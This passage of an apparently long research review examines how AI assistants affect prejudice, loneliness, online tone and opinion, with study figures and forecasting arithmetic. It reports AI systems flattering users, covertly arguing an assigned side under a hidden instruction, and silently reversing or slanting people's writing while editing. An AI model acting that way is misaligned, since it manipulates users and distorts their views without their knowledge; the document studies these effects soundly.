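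Chatbots have also weakened false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% among people who held it, and that the effect was undiminished after two months. By contrast, most of the warmer feelings towards political opponents that other chatbots produced faded within weeks. The effect of correcting a factual claim may last longer than that of improving a feeling, so a chatbot may do better against prejudice that rests on a specific falsehood. Costello and colleagues later reported that the approach also weakened belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

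### Warnings about bias

People discount arguments from a source they think is on the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how much this reduces a chatbot's ability to persuade. In December 2025 and January 2026, they studied 2,144 Americans who each held one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed that belief with GPT-4.1, which tried to change their minds while staying truthful. Before the conversation, a quarter of them read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

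Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (margin of error 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strong one. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued more. The effects on Democrats and Republicans were statistically indistinguishable.

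Williams-Ceci and colleagues, by contrast, found that warning people about a biased writing assistant, before or after they used it, did not reduce its influence. The difference may lie in what the warnings claimed. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the messages about the opposing party reduced persuasion significantly more than a message saying only that chatbots can be biased and that AI companies try to correct this. It is also easier to argue with a chatbot that is visibly arguing than with a suggestion that appears in the middle of one's own sentence.

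A forecaster therefore can't treat the effect of a slanted model as fixed. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and in the group that received no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against them. If that belief spreads, a left-leaning model will persuade Republicans less, even when it corrects them accurately.

### What the trends would predict anyway

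If assistants change prejudice across a whole country, the change will have to show up against trends that began long before ChatGPT.

The longest record of implicit bias comes from Project Implicit, which also supplied the bias series in the forecasting tournaments. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed more than seven million of its American tests from 2007 to 2020. Implicit bias about sexual orientation fell by 65%, about race by 26% and about skin tone by 25%, while implicit bias about age, disability and body weight changed little. In separate work they found that implicit associations of men with careers and women with family also weakened, but by less than a fifth over about a decade. The volunteers are younger and more liberal than Americans overall, but the declines appeared across most groups.

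Explicit prejudice has mostly fallen as well. The share of Americans who told Gallup they approve of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. That is so close to 100% that the question could detect an effect of assistants only if they made attitudes worse.

The naive benchmark for racial bias is therefore a continued decline. A fall of 26% in 13 years is about 2.3% a year, which would bring a further fall of about 9% in the four years after ChatGPT appeared. A fall of only 4% would not show that assistants had caused the 5-point shortfall, because the trend could have slowed for other reasons. Bias against gay people had fallen faster than any other kind, but Charlesworth and Eli Finkel reported in 2025 that it had risen by around 10% since 2020. Extending the old trend would have predicted a further fall. The rise began about two years before ChatGPT,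 but someone who started measuring in November 2022 could easily have attributed it to AI.

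## Does regular use change loneliness and life satisfaction?

The best experiment so far suggests that regular use of AI assistants makes people slightly lonelier. It found no effect on their mood or wider wellbeing, and other studies give little reason to expect a change in life satisfaction large enough for a national survey to detect.

Like prejudice, social contact was changing long before ChatGPT. Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl combined 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried a device that recorded short samples of their day. From 2005 to 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year, or 28% in total, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

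### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. The comparison group also quit briefly, as in the 2020 Facebook experiment, so its members had less reason to drop out or to guess which answers the researchers hoped for. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Those who stayed off AI assistants for the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus.

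Most of these people used AI mainly for practical tasks rather than for company. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent purpose, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. Any effect of AI on these people's loneliness therefore probably came through practical uses, such as questions about recipes, shopping and work.

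| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD | No, narrowly |
| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 SD | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 SD | No |
| Mood and broader wellbeing | Close to zero or too small to detect | No |

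The gap between the groups' daily reports of how many people they met, and for how long, widened over the two weeks. In their written answers, 41.5% of those who had quit described better social lives and 42.3% described little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to other people instead of an assistant, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Others said they had fewer distractions or paid more attention in conversations.

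Zhao and colleagues also found that changes in socializing after one week partly accounted for the fall in loneliness at the end of the study. That fits with assistants displacing human contact, but the researchers only randomized who gave up AI. People who felt less lonely for another reason might have gone out more as a result.

Heavier daily users did not gain more from quitting, which fits less well with the idea that time with AI crowds out time with people. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. The researchers suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, but early adopters may also differ from people who joined later.

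Two weeks after the experiment, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had quit for two weeks were still less lonely than the comparison group, now by 0.16 SD, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They also said they were using AI much less, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. It's therefore unclear whether the effect lasted because people changed their AI habits, because they kept up their new contacts, or for some other reason.

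### How far to trust the result

The researchers planned the study to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. As a rule of thumb, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations if it has this many people in each group:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

That gives about 180 people per group for an effect of 0.3 SD and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1 SD. Zhao and colleagues had just over 300 per group, although surveying everyone several times made their estimates more precise. In a small study, an effect this small usually reaches statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated it. The reported p-value of 0.028 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect on loneliness could be almost nothing.

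The lack of an effect on mood is just as uncertain. Quitting Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD, and it took nearly 20,000 participants to establish that. In the AI study, the estimated improvement from quitting was 0.076 SD at follow-up, but with so few participants it was far from significant. Giving up assistants could help mood as much as giving up Facebook does, and this study would probably have missed it.

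More people dropped out of the comparison group (26%) than out of the group that quit for two weeks (14%). This is unusual, and a likely reason is that the group that quit was offered an $80 bonus and the comparison group only $5.71. The researchers reweighted the data to account for dropouts and got similar estimates. Participants knew what they had given up, though, and someone who has just gone two weeks without AI may look for signs that it was worth it. About a fifth of those who quit and finished the study broke the rules at least once, which would instead make the effect look smaller than it was.

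Participants also had to be willing to quit for $40 a week, or about $170 a month. The LEAP experts guessed that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 a month. The experiment therefore probably left out the people most attached to their assistants, and we don't know whether quitting would have helped them more or made them unhappy.

### Giving people a chatbot

In an OpenAI and MIT study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and whether they discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The 981 people who finished were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less at the end than at the start. The study had no group without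 a chatbot, so the researchers warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Journalists most often repeated the finding that heavier users ended up lonelier, socialized less with real people and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized study. Fang and colleagues randomized the voice and the subject, but participants decided how long to talk, from about one minute a day to 28. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a person whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have been lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, regardless of ChatGPT's effect on them.

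The differences between the randomized groups were tiny. Voice users were a little less lonely than text users, though this advantage shrank with longer daily use. People assigned to discuss personal subjects were a little lonelier than those who could talk about whatever they liked.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations alongside the experiment, using software to look for signs of emotion such as pet names or requests for support. Most of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed such signs in hardly any of their conversations, but the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few in more than half. Likewise, in the experiment, the heaviest users were the ones whose social contact fell and whose dependence rose significantly.

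If emotional use is this concentrated, an average across all users is a poor guide to how such use affects the people it might help or harm most. Those people can also drop out before a study ends. The experiment recruited 2,539 participants, and fewer than four in ten finished it. OpenAI employees worked on both papers, which gave the team access to data that outsiders rarely see and gave the company an interest in the results.

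### Relief now, loneliness later

Experiments that measure loneliness right after a chat with a companion chatbot, designed to act like a friend, have found much more encouraging results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale among those who talked to the chatbot, about as much as among those who talked to a person. YouTube had no significant effect, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group, but in a second experiment daily chats reduced loneliness throughout a week. The chats seem to have helped mainly because people felt heard.

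Psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tried this for longer, with 296 students in their first term. For two weeks, the students chatted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another first-year student they didn't know, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. But after two weeks, only the students who had texted a person were significantly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in both the Sam and diary groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

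Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth can't explain the difference. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks students benefit from having someone to support in return.

| Study | What people did | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One 15-minute chat with a companion | Before the chat | About 7 points lower out of 100 |
| UBC | Two weeks of daily chats with a companion | A one-sentence diary | No difference |
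| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks of ChatGPT | Before the study | Slightly lower |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | 0.10 SD lower |

These results can all be right because the studies measure different things. Suppose someone comes home lonely on a Tuesday and talks to a chatbot for 15 minutes. She feels better than if she had sat in silence, and about as good as if she had phoned a friend. But the phone call might have led to plans for Saturday, and the friend might have called her the following week. A questionnaire on Tuesday evening would record her relief but not any later contact she missed. To detect that, a researcher would have to follow her until at least the weekend and compare her with someone who phoned a friend.

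The harm also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Someone with nobody to phone gets the relief without giving up human contact. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC study, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and nothing else is available. The study covered only students, but she thinks chatbot companions could be valuable for isolated elderly people.

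People who use assistants for practical tasks may fare worse. Asking an assistant for a recipe doesn't comfort anyone, but it can replace a call to a parent. Assistants also save time, and Zhao and colleagues considered beforehand that users might spend it with friends. Their results suggest that the lost contact mattered more for these users.

An assistant might also change how users feel about the people in their lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. The flattering AI immediately gave people the kind of support they associate with close friends and family. After three weeks, its users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from them, and were less satisfied with their real social contact. Most preferred the flattering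 style because it made them feel understood.

The evidence of longer-term harm comes from overlapping research teams. Diyi Yang of Stanford worked on both the deactivation experiment and the flattery studies, and Dunn worked on several of the others. Replications by other groups would be very valuable, though the overlap is no reason to doubt any one result.

### What surveys of young people can tell us

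Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A median of 93% across the countries reported a close in-person friendship. About 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

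Other surveys used slightly different questions and got different figures. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. But more of them found it easy to confide in friends (68%) or parents (61%). The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, a survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France, found that learning and research were still the main uses.

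In the Gallup study, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. The researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. The first explanation could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely and that AI friends have no effect on anyone. If half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others try an AI friend, about 46% of users will be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users.

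| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI friend | 150 | 175 | 46% |
| Don't | 150 | 525 | 22% |

In this table, users are twice as likely to be lonely as non-users, although AI has made nobody lonelier. Such a table could also hide a benefit. If 30 of the 150 lonely users had stopped being lonely because of their AI friends, 37% of users would still be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users.

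Gallup's sample is also a limitation, because in 14 of the 16 countries the researchers used online panels that don't give everyone a known chance of selection (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate*, 2026). The 33% figure may therefore be too high, as with the Oxford survey of Britain.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, which helps to show which changes came first. People who became more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often afterward, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Both links were small. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more afterward, but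 using chatbots more didn't predict feeling less connected. Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call the pattern a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could affect both isolation and chatbot use.

Researchers also disagree about whom AI companions help. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. A large study of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, instead found that the positive link between companion use and wellbeing was strongest among the loneliest. Neither study is an experiment, and the countries, apps and reasons for use may all differ.

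National figures are even less helpful for working out the cause. YouGov found that the share of Australians who felt lonely fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while people increasingly used chatbots to express personal thoughts and feelings. These figures can't show that chatbots caused the fall, because much else happened in Australia over the same period. A swing of 10 points in eight months is also a problem for forecasters, because it would hide an effect of 0.1 SD.

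### Does any of this reach life satisfaction?

There is little evidence so far that regular use changes loneliness or life satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in broader wellbeing, either after two weeks or at the follow-up. They cite two other studies, by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), that found little change over similar periods. A few weeks may be too short to show a change, since friendships fade slowly. Someone could also feel somewhat lonelier and still give their life the same rating.

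Family circumstances matter far more for life satisfaction than language model use does. In the Gallup youth survey, people with comfortable family finances, a safe home and a strong relationship with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than people with the opposite circumstances. Even if the whole effect of regular use on loneliness carried over to life satisfaction, it would be about 0.2 points, a seventeenth of that gap.

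The LEAP panel's forecast that world life satisfaction will hardly change by 2040 therefore looks sensible. But part of the panel expected gains for some people and losses for others, and both may happen. Assistants could help people who have nobody to talk to or who use them to prepare for hard conversations, and hurt people who drift away from their friends. There is some evidence for both effects. In one of Dunn's other experiments, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to have it with the real person.

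Suppose that in some country 20% of people gain half a step on the ladder and 10% lose a whole step. The average doesn't move at all:

0.20 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 1 = 0

If one person in ten became much less satisfied and other people's gains kept the average the same, the spread of answers would hardly reveal the change either. If the gains and losses were unrelated to how satisfied people were to begin with, a standard deviation of 2.00 would rise only to about 2.04, which is within the margin of error of a survey of 1,000 people. If the losses fell on people who were already 1.5 steps below the average, it would rise to about 2.11, which the same survey could only just detect.

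## Has the tone of online discussion changed?

On Reddit's largest political forum, comments became slightly less hostile in the months after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT was probably not the main reason. Since then, language models have written or edited a growing share of online text, so its tone is a less reliable sign of how people feel.

### The Reddit study

In January 2026 researchers released a study of 6.9 million comments by 334,002 users of the forum r/politics. They scored the political slant of each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its language with speeches in the US Congress. They also scored hostility, toxicity and emotional tone.

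Political talk changes with the calendar, so comparing the autumn before ChatGPT's release with the winter after it would prove little. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over the same months a year earlier:

effect = (winter 2022–23 − autumn 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − autumn 2021)

For example, if hostility fell by 3 points after ChatGPT's release and by 1 point a year earlier, the estimated effect is a fall of 2 points. This estimate is right only if hostility would have fallen by 1 point again without ChatGPT. Anything else that made one of the two years unusual will look like an effect of ChatGPT.

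The researchers concluded that ChatGPT made liberal-leaning authors' comments more liberal and conservative-leaning authors' comments more conservative, while hostility and toxicity fell. Slant changed by about 0.003 on a scale 2 points long, which the researchers equate with moving a median comment into the most extreme 30%.

Both descriptions can be accurate if nearly all comments have almost the same score. If the scores follow a bell curve, moving from the median to the top 30% takes about half a standard deviation, so the standard deviation would be about 0.006. A comment can then move past many others in the ranking without a reader noticing. The measure's zero point is also odd, because it groups about 3.4 million comments with conservative-leaning authors and 2.2 million with liberal-leaning ones, on a forum known for leaning left.

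### What moved, and in which year

Readers can use the study's regression tables to calculate the change in slant for each year separately. The researchers counted authors as active if they posted more than about 20 comments between June and December 2021, which put them in the top tenth.

| Authors | Change from autumn 2021 to winter | Change from autumn 2022 to winter | Estimated effect of ChatGPT |
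|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning, active | 0.0021 right | 0.0001 left | 0.0022 left |
| Liberal-leaning, less active | 0.0084 right | 0.0002 right | 0.0082 left |
| Conservative-leaning, active | 0.0022 left | 0.0003 left | 0.0019 right |
| Conservative-leaning, less active | 0.0073 left | 0.0001 left | 0.0072 right |

Hardly anyone's slant moved after ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from the previous year, when both groups drifted toward the centre.

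That drift could be a side effect of how the researchers grouped people. If they sorted authors into liberals and conservatives by their comments in autumn 2021, some people would have landed in the liberal group because a few of their comments happened to sound liberal that season, and they would have looked less liberal in every later season. This is called regression to the mean. It should be strongest among people who post little, and the drift was three to four times as large among less active authors. The slant scores were also closer to the centre in all three later seasons than in autumn 2021. This doesn't prove that the estimate comes from the grouping, but it is a simpler explanation than ChatGPT having kept people from moving.

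The finding that active authors posted more after ChatGPT's release has the same problem. Their output fell by about 5 comments a month in the first winter and 2.5 in the second.

The fall in hostility is more convincing because it did happen in the winter after ChatGPT's release, in all four groups. But the estimated effect was about three times as large among active authors as among less active ones, and the researchers believe the less active authors were the ones using ChatGPT. The autumn of 2022 also included a midterm election campaign, and active authors might well have calmed down once it was over, though the researchers ran several tests that they say make this explanation unlikely. The fall in toxicity was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of the four groups, and the comments' emotional tone stayed about the same.

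### Too few users

Few people were using ChatGPT that winter. In 2023, only 18% of US adults had ever used it, according to Pew figures reproduced by the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), and most of that year came after the study period ended.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for AI-written text in 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. In r/politics its share of comments peaked at 1.28%, in September 2023. They counted only long comments that their detector was almost certain about, and a slightly looser threshold doubled their overall estimate. If 2.6% of comments were AI-written, and those comments accounted for the whole shift in slant, they would have to differ from the rest by this much:

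0.003 ÷ 0.026 ≈ 0.12

That is about 20 times the standard deviation estimated above. ChatGPT could have had a larger effect if it changed how people wrote without its help, but there is no evidence that it did so in those three months.

The Reddit researchers did find that replies they classed as ChatGPT's leaned toward the view of whatever they answered, as a sycophantic model's would. They say this hardens opinion when people on the same side talk to each other and softens it when opponents do. The finding depends on identifying ChatGPT's replies correctly, which is difficult when there are so few. If 100 of 10,000 comments are AI-written, a detector that catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the human ones will flag 199 comments, about half of them human. Both teams tried to limit such errors, the Reddit researchers by repeating the analysis with different cut-offs.

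La Cava and colleagues' detector also flagged some r/teenagers comments from before ChatGPT existed as AI text. These comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation. The researchers attribute them to earlier text generators, but teenagers could have written some of them.

AI comments in the discussion forums expressed less conflict and more admiration than human ones, so political forums may look more polite as the share of AI comments grows.

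### What happens when a model edits a post

More people probably use AI to improve their own writing than to write whole comments, and even light editing can change the content. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using comments from a human expert. The students had revised the essays themselves using the same comments, so the models' revisions could be compared with theirs.

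The students' revisions changed the amount of emotional language by less than 5% in most categories. The models' revisions used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. They also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, removing much of the first person. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the first claim, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

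Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a model were 69% more likely to end up neutral than those without one. But participants chose how much to use the model, and people with no strong view on the question may have been happier to let it answer.

Language models can also change the political slant of posts. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, researchers from Oxford and Potsdam gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 topics and told them to preserve the author's voice and meaning. Google's Gemma made posts more favourable to abortion and to concern about climate change. Several models also shifted posts towards supporting gun control and opposing the death penalty (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion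 at scale, new study finds*).

Some of this may be a preference for positive wording rather than a political slant. Gemma made posts more favourable towards every topic tested except atheism, and the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The models' own stated opinions were only moderately correlated (0.41) with how they changed other people's posts, and on atheism the opinions and the changes went in opposite directions.

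The researchers then simulated what such edits would do to a social network. In their model, people repeatedly average their starting opinion with the opinions their contacts seem to hold. If a model edits everyone's posts and everyone is equally stubborn, the average opinion eventually shifts by:

shift = bias × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here the bias is the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once, λ is the weight people give their starting opinion, and m is the share of a difference of opinion that survives editing. With m at 0.9, a 1-point bias produces a shift of about 2.9 points if λ is 0.2 and about 0.6 points if λ is 0.6. In simulations on real networks, the largest shift was 8.9 times the original bias.

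The result therefore depends on the paper's assumption about how stubborn people are. In the eight-week experiment with a slanted assistant, occasional hidden arguments hardly moved people's views, which suggests that a high λ is more realistic. Platforms can also drop such tools. LinkedIn, the best-known case, discontinued its post-improving feature shortly after the paper was submitted.

A platform can also influence a discussion without editing anyone's post. X has a button that asks Grok to explain a post, and the researchers recreated this feature for 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the post's view more often when it was pro-life than pro-choice. The researchers traced this to one line in X's public instructions telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed the line, the imbalance was no longer significant.

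Suggested replies, like the short ones email programs offer, also change tone. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who could use them wrote faster and more positively, and that their conversation partners felt closer to them. People rated a partner less favourably if they suspected the partner of using suggested replies.

### How much online text do models write?

Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from a tenth to a half, mostly because they count different things.

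| Kind of text | Period | Share with signs of AI writing or editing |
|---|---|---|
| English-language webpages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Webpages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Webpages in a sample covering several languages | August 2026 | nearly 25% |
| Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | about 35% |
| New online articles | January 2025 to March 2026 | about 50% |
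| Long LinkedIn posts | 2026 | more than 40% |
| Reddit posts | January 2022 to July 2024 | about 2.5% |

The first two figures come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew study that tested 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web. The low figure includes pages from before 2022, which ChatGPT couldn't have written. The high figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which are 10% to 15% of the total and may not be typical.

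*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated the 25% figure from more than 5 million pages. Its sample included other languages, in which AI text is rarer than in English, so language can't explain why its estimate is higher than Pew's 10%. Different detectors or thresholds may be the reason. AI text was most common on the pages with the fewest connections to the rest of the web, so people probably read less of it than these shares suggest.

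The estimate for new websites comes from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), and the blog Marginal Revolution quotes it from the abstract. The figure for articles comes from the company Graphite. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports that the share reached 48% in the second year after ChatGPT's launch and has stayed near 50% since about January 2025.

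Detectors are more reliable on large collections than on single pages. The Pew Research Center team found that their detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms. It agreed with a commercial version from the company that made it on 96% of pages, but the two would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages are human-written.

None of these estimates covers ordinary political posts on X or Facebook in 2026. Detectors need long texts, sites that require a login are underrepresented in web archives, and platforms have made their data harder for researchers to get. AI text may be less common in political posts than elsewhere. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes nearly a million LinkedIn posts. The 20% of people who used AI most wrote about politics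 in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the 20% who used it least.

But the use of AI to write posts will probably keep growing. Among posts by the same author, those that scored 0.1 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of AI involvement got 1.5% more reactions and comments, mostly because they were longer and contained fewer links.

### Whose tone is it?

Suppose that models write or polish a share s of posts, and shift the tone of each one by an average of d. Then:

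measured tone = tone people would have written + s × d

If the AI-written share of posts rises from 0 to 0.4, and AI text scores 0.05 higher than human text on VADER's scale from −1 to +1, average tone rises by 0.02 without any change in how people feel. An analyst could subtract this effect if both numbers were known, but it is uncertain even whether AI text is more positive or more negative than human text. Dolezal and colleagues associated the spread of AI text with more positive sentiment online. Wu and colleagues found that LinkedIn users' AI-assisted posts were slightly less positive than their other posts, by 0.4% of a standard deviation for each 0.1 of AI involvement. A survey, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), describes AI text as consistently more neutral than human text, with studies disagreeing about whether it is more positive or more negative. The difference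 probably depends on the model, the platform and what the user asked for, all of which change over time.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three models polish human-written texts, which reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. The polished texts mostly kept their subject matter but revealed less about their authors, including their personality and political leanings. The researchers also found that Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts had become more uniform since ChatGPT's release, though the link with AI use was unclear for the news articles.

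That is a particular problem for measures that infer feelings from word choice, like the software that scored Twitter posts for the 2020 forecasting tournaments. If the organisers repeated the tournaments today with the same software, forecasters would also have to predict how many people let a model write their posts, and which model they use.

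## Why do experimental effects not add up to a forecast?

A forecaster who wants to turn an experiment into a prediction about a whole country will probably multiply four numbers:

population shift = share of people who use assistants × share of users who meet the relevant content × effect on those who meet it × share of the effect that lasts

The formula is a quick check on alarming claims. Pew found that 8% of US adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, which covers the first two terms. Suppose that all of them had an openly persuasive conversation, that it moved them by 0.36 SD, as in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, and that 40% of the effect lasted until they voted:

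0.08 × 0.36 × 0.4 ≈ 0.012 SD

Even this tiny figure is on the high side, because most people who ask assistants about elections want facts. Reaching it would also require the assistants of rival companies to all argue for the same side.

### Checking the formula against a field experiment

The eight-week experiment shows how badly the formula can go wrong when a forecaster borrows a number from a survey experiment. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Someone who knew only that, and the effect of the open conversation, would have predicted:

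0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD

The measured effect was 0.034 SD, or about 0.068 SD per exposed person. That is about a fifth of the expected 0.36 SD per exposed person, probably because a passing mention persuades people far less than a whole conversation does.

A forecast for the whole country can start from the measured effect instead, but it still needs an assumption for every term.

| Term | Value | What it assumes |
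|---|---|---|
| People who use assistants | 0.25 | A quarter of adults use an assistant as much as the participants did, and react as they did |
| Users who meet the argument | 0.51 | The company argues as sparingly as the researchers did, on a subject that comes up as often |
| Effect on those who meet it | 0.068 SD | The instruction had no effect on people who never heard the assistant argue its side |
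| Share that lasts | 1 | Nothing fades after the eight weeks |

0.25 × 0.51 × 0.068 × 1 ≈ 0.009 SD

The calculation also assumes that assistants push everyone in the same direction. In the experiment they argued against whatever each person already thought, so supporters and opponents of basic income moved towards each other. If a company did that to a quarter of the country, average support might not change.

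The last row is the least realistic. In an earlier pilot on another subject, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either argued that it benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 SD during the pilot and 0.10 SD three weeks later, so 58% of the effect remained. After about nine weeks, the difference was 0.03 SD, or 16% of the original effect, and no longer significant.

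### Why the terms can't be multiplied safely

Exposure depends heavily on the subject. On the researchers' platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, 0.7% the war in Iran, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. An assistant that waited for a natural opening would find 45 times as many openings to discuss the economy as abortion. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Even with a good estimate of persuasiveness, a forecast is therefore mostly guesswork if exposure has to be guessed.

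*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) considers both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. It combines two survey experiments with a simulation of what it would cost to persuade voters. It concludes that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial threat to democracy, because it is hard to expose large numbers of people to them.

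Velez and colleagues point out that users who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people's attitudes are the hardest to change. In an extreme invented case, half the users talk politics constantly and never change their minds, while the other half never talk politics but would move by 0.2 SD if they did. Average exposure is 50% and the average effect is 0.1 SD, so multiplying them predicts a shift of 0.05 SD, but the true shift is zero.

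### What assistants replace

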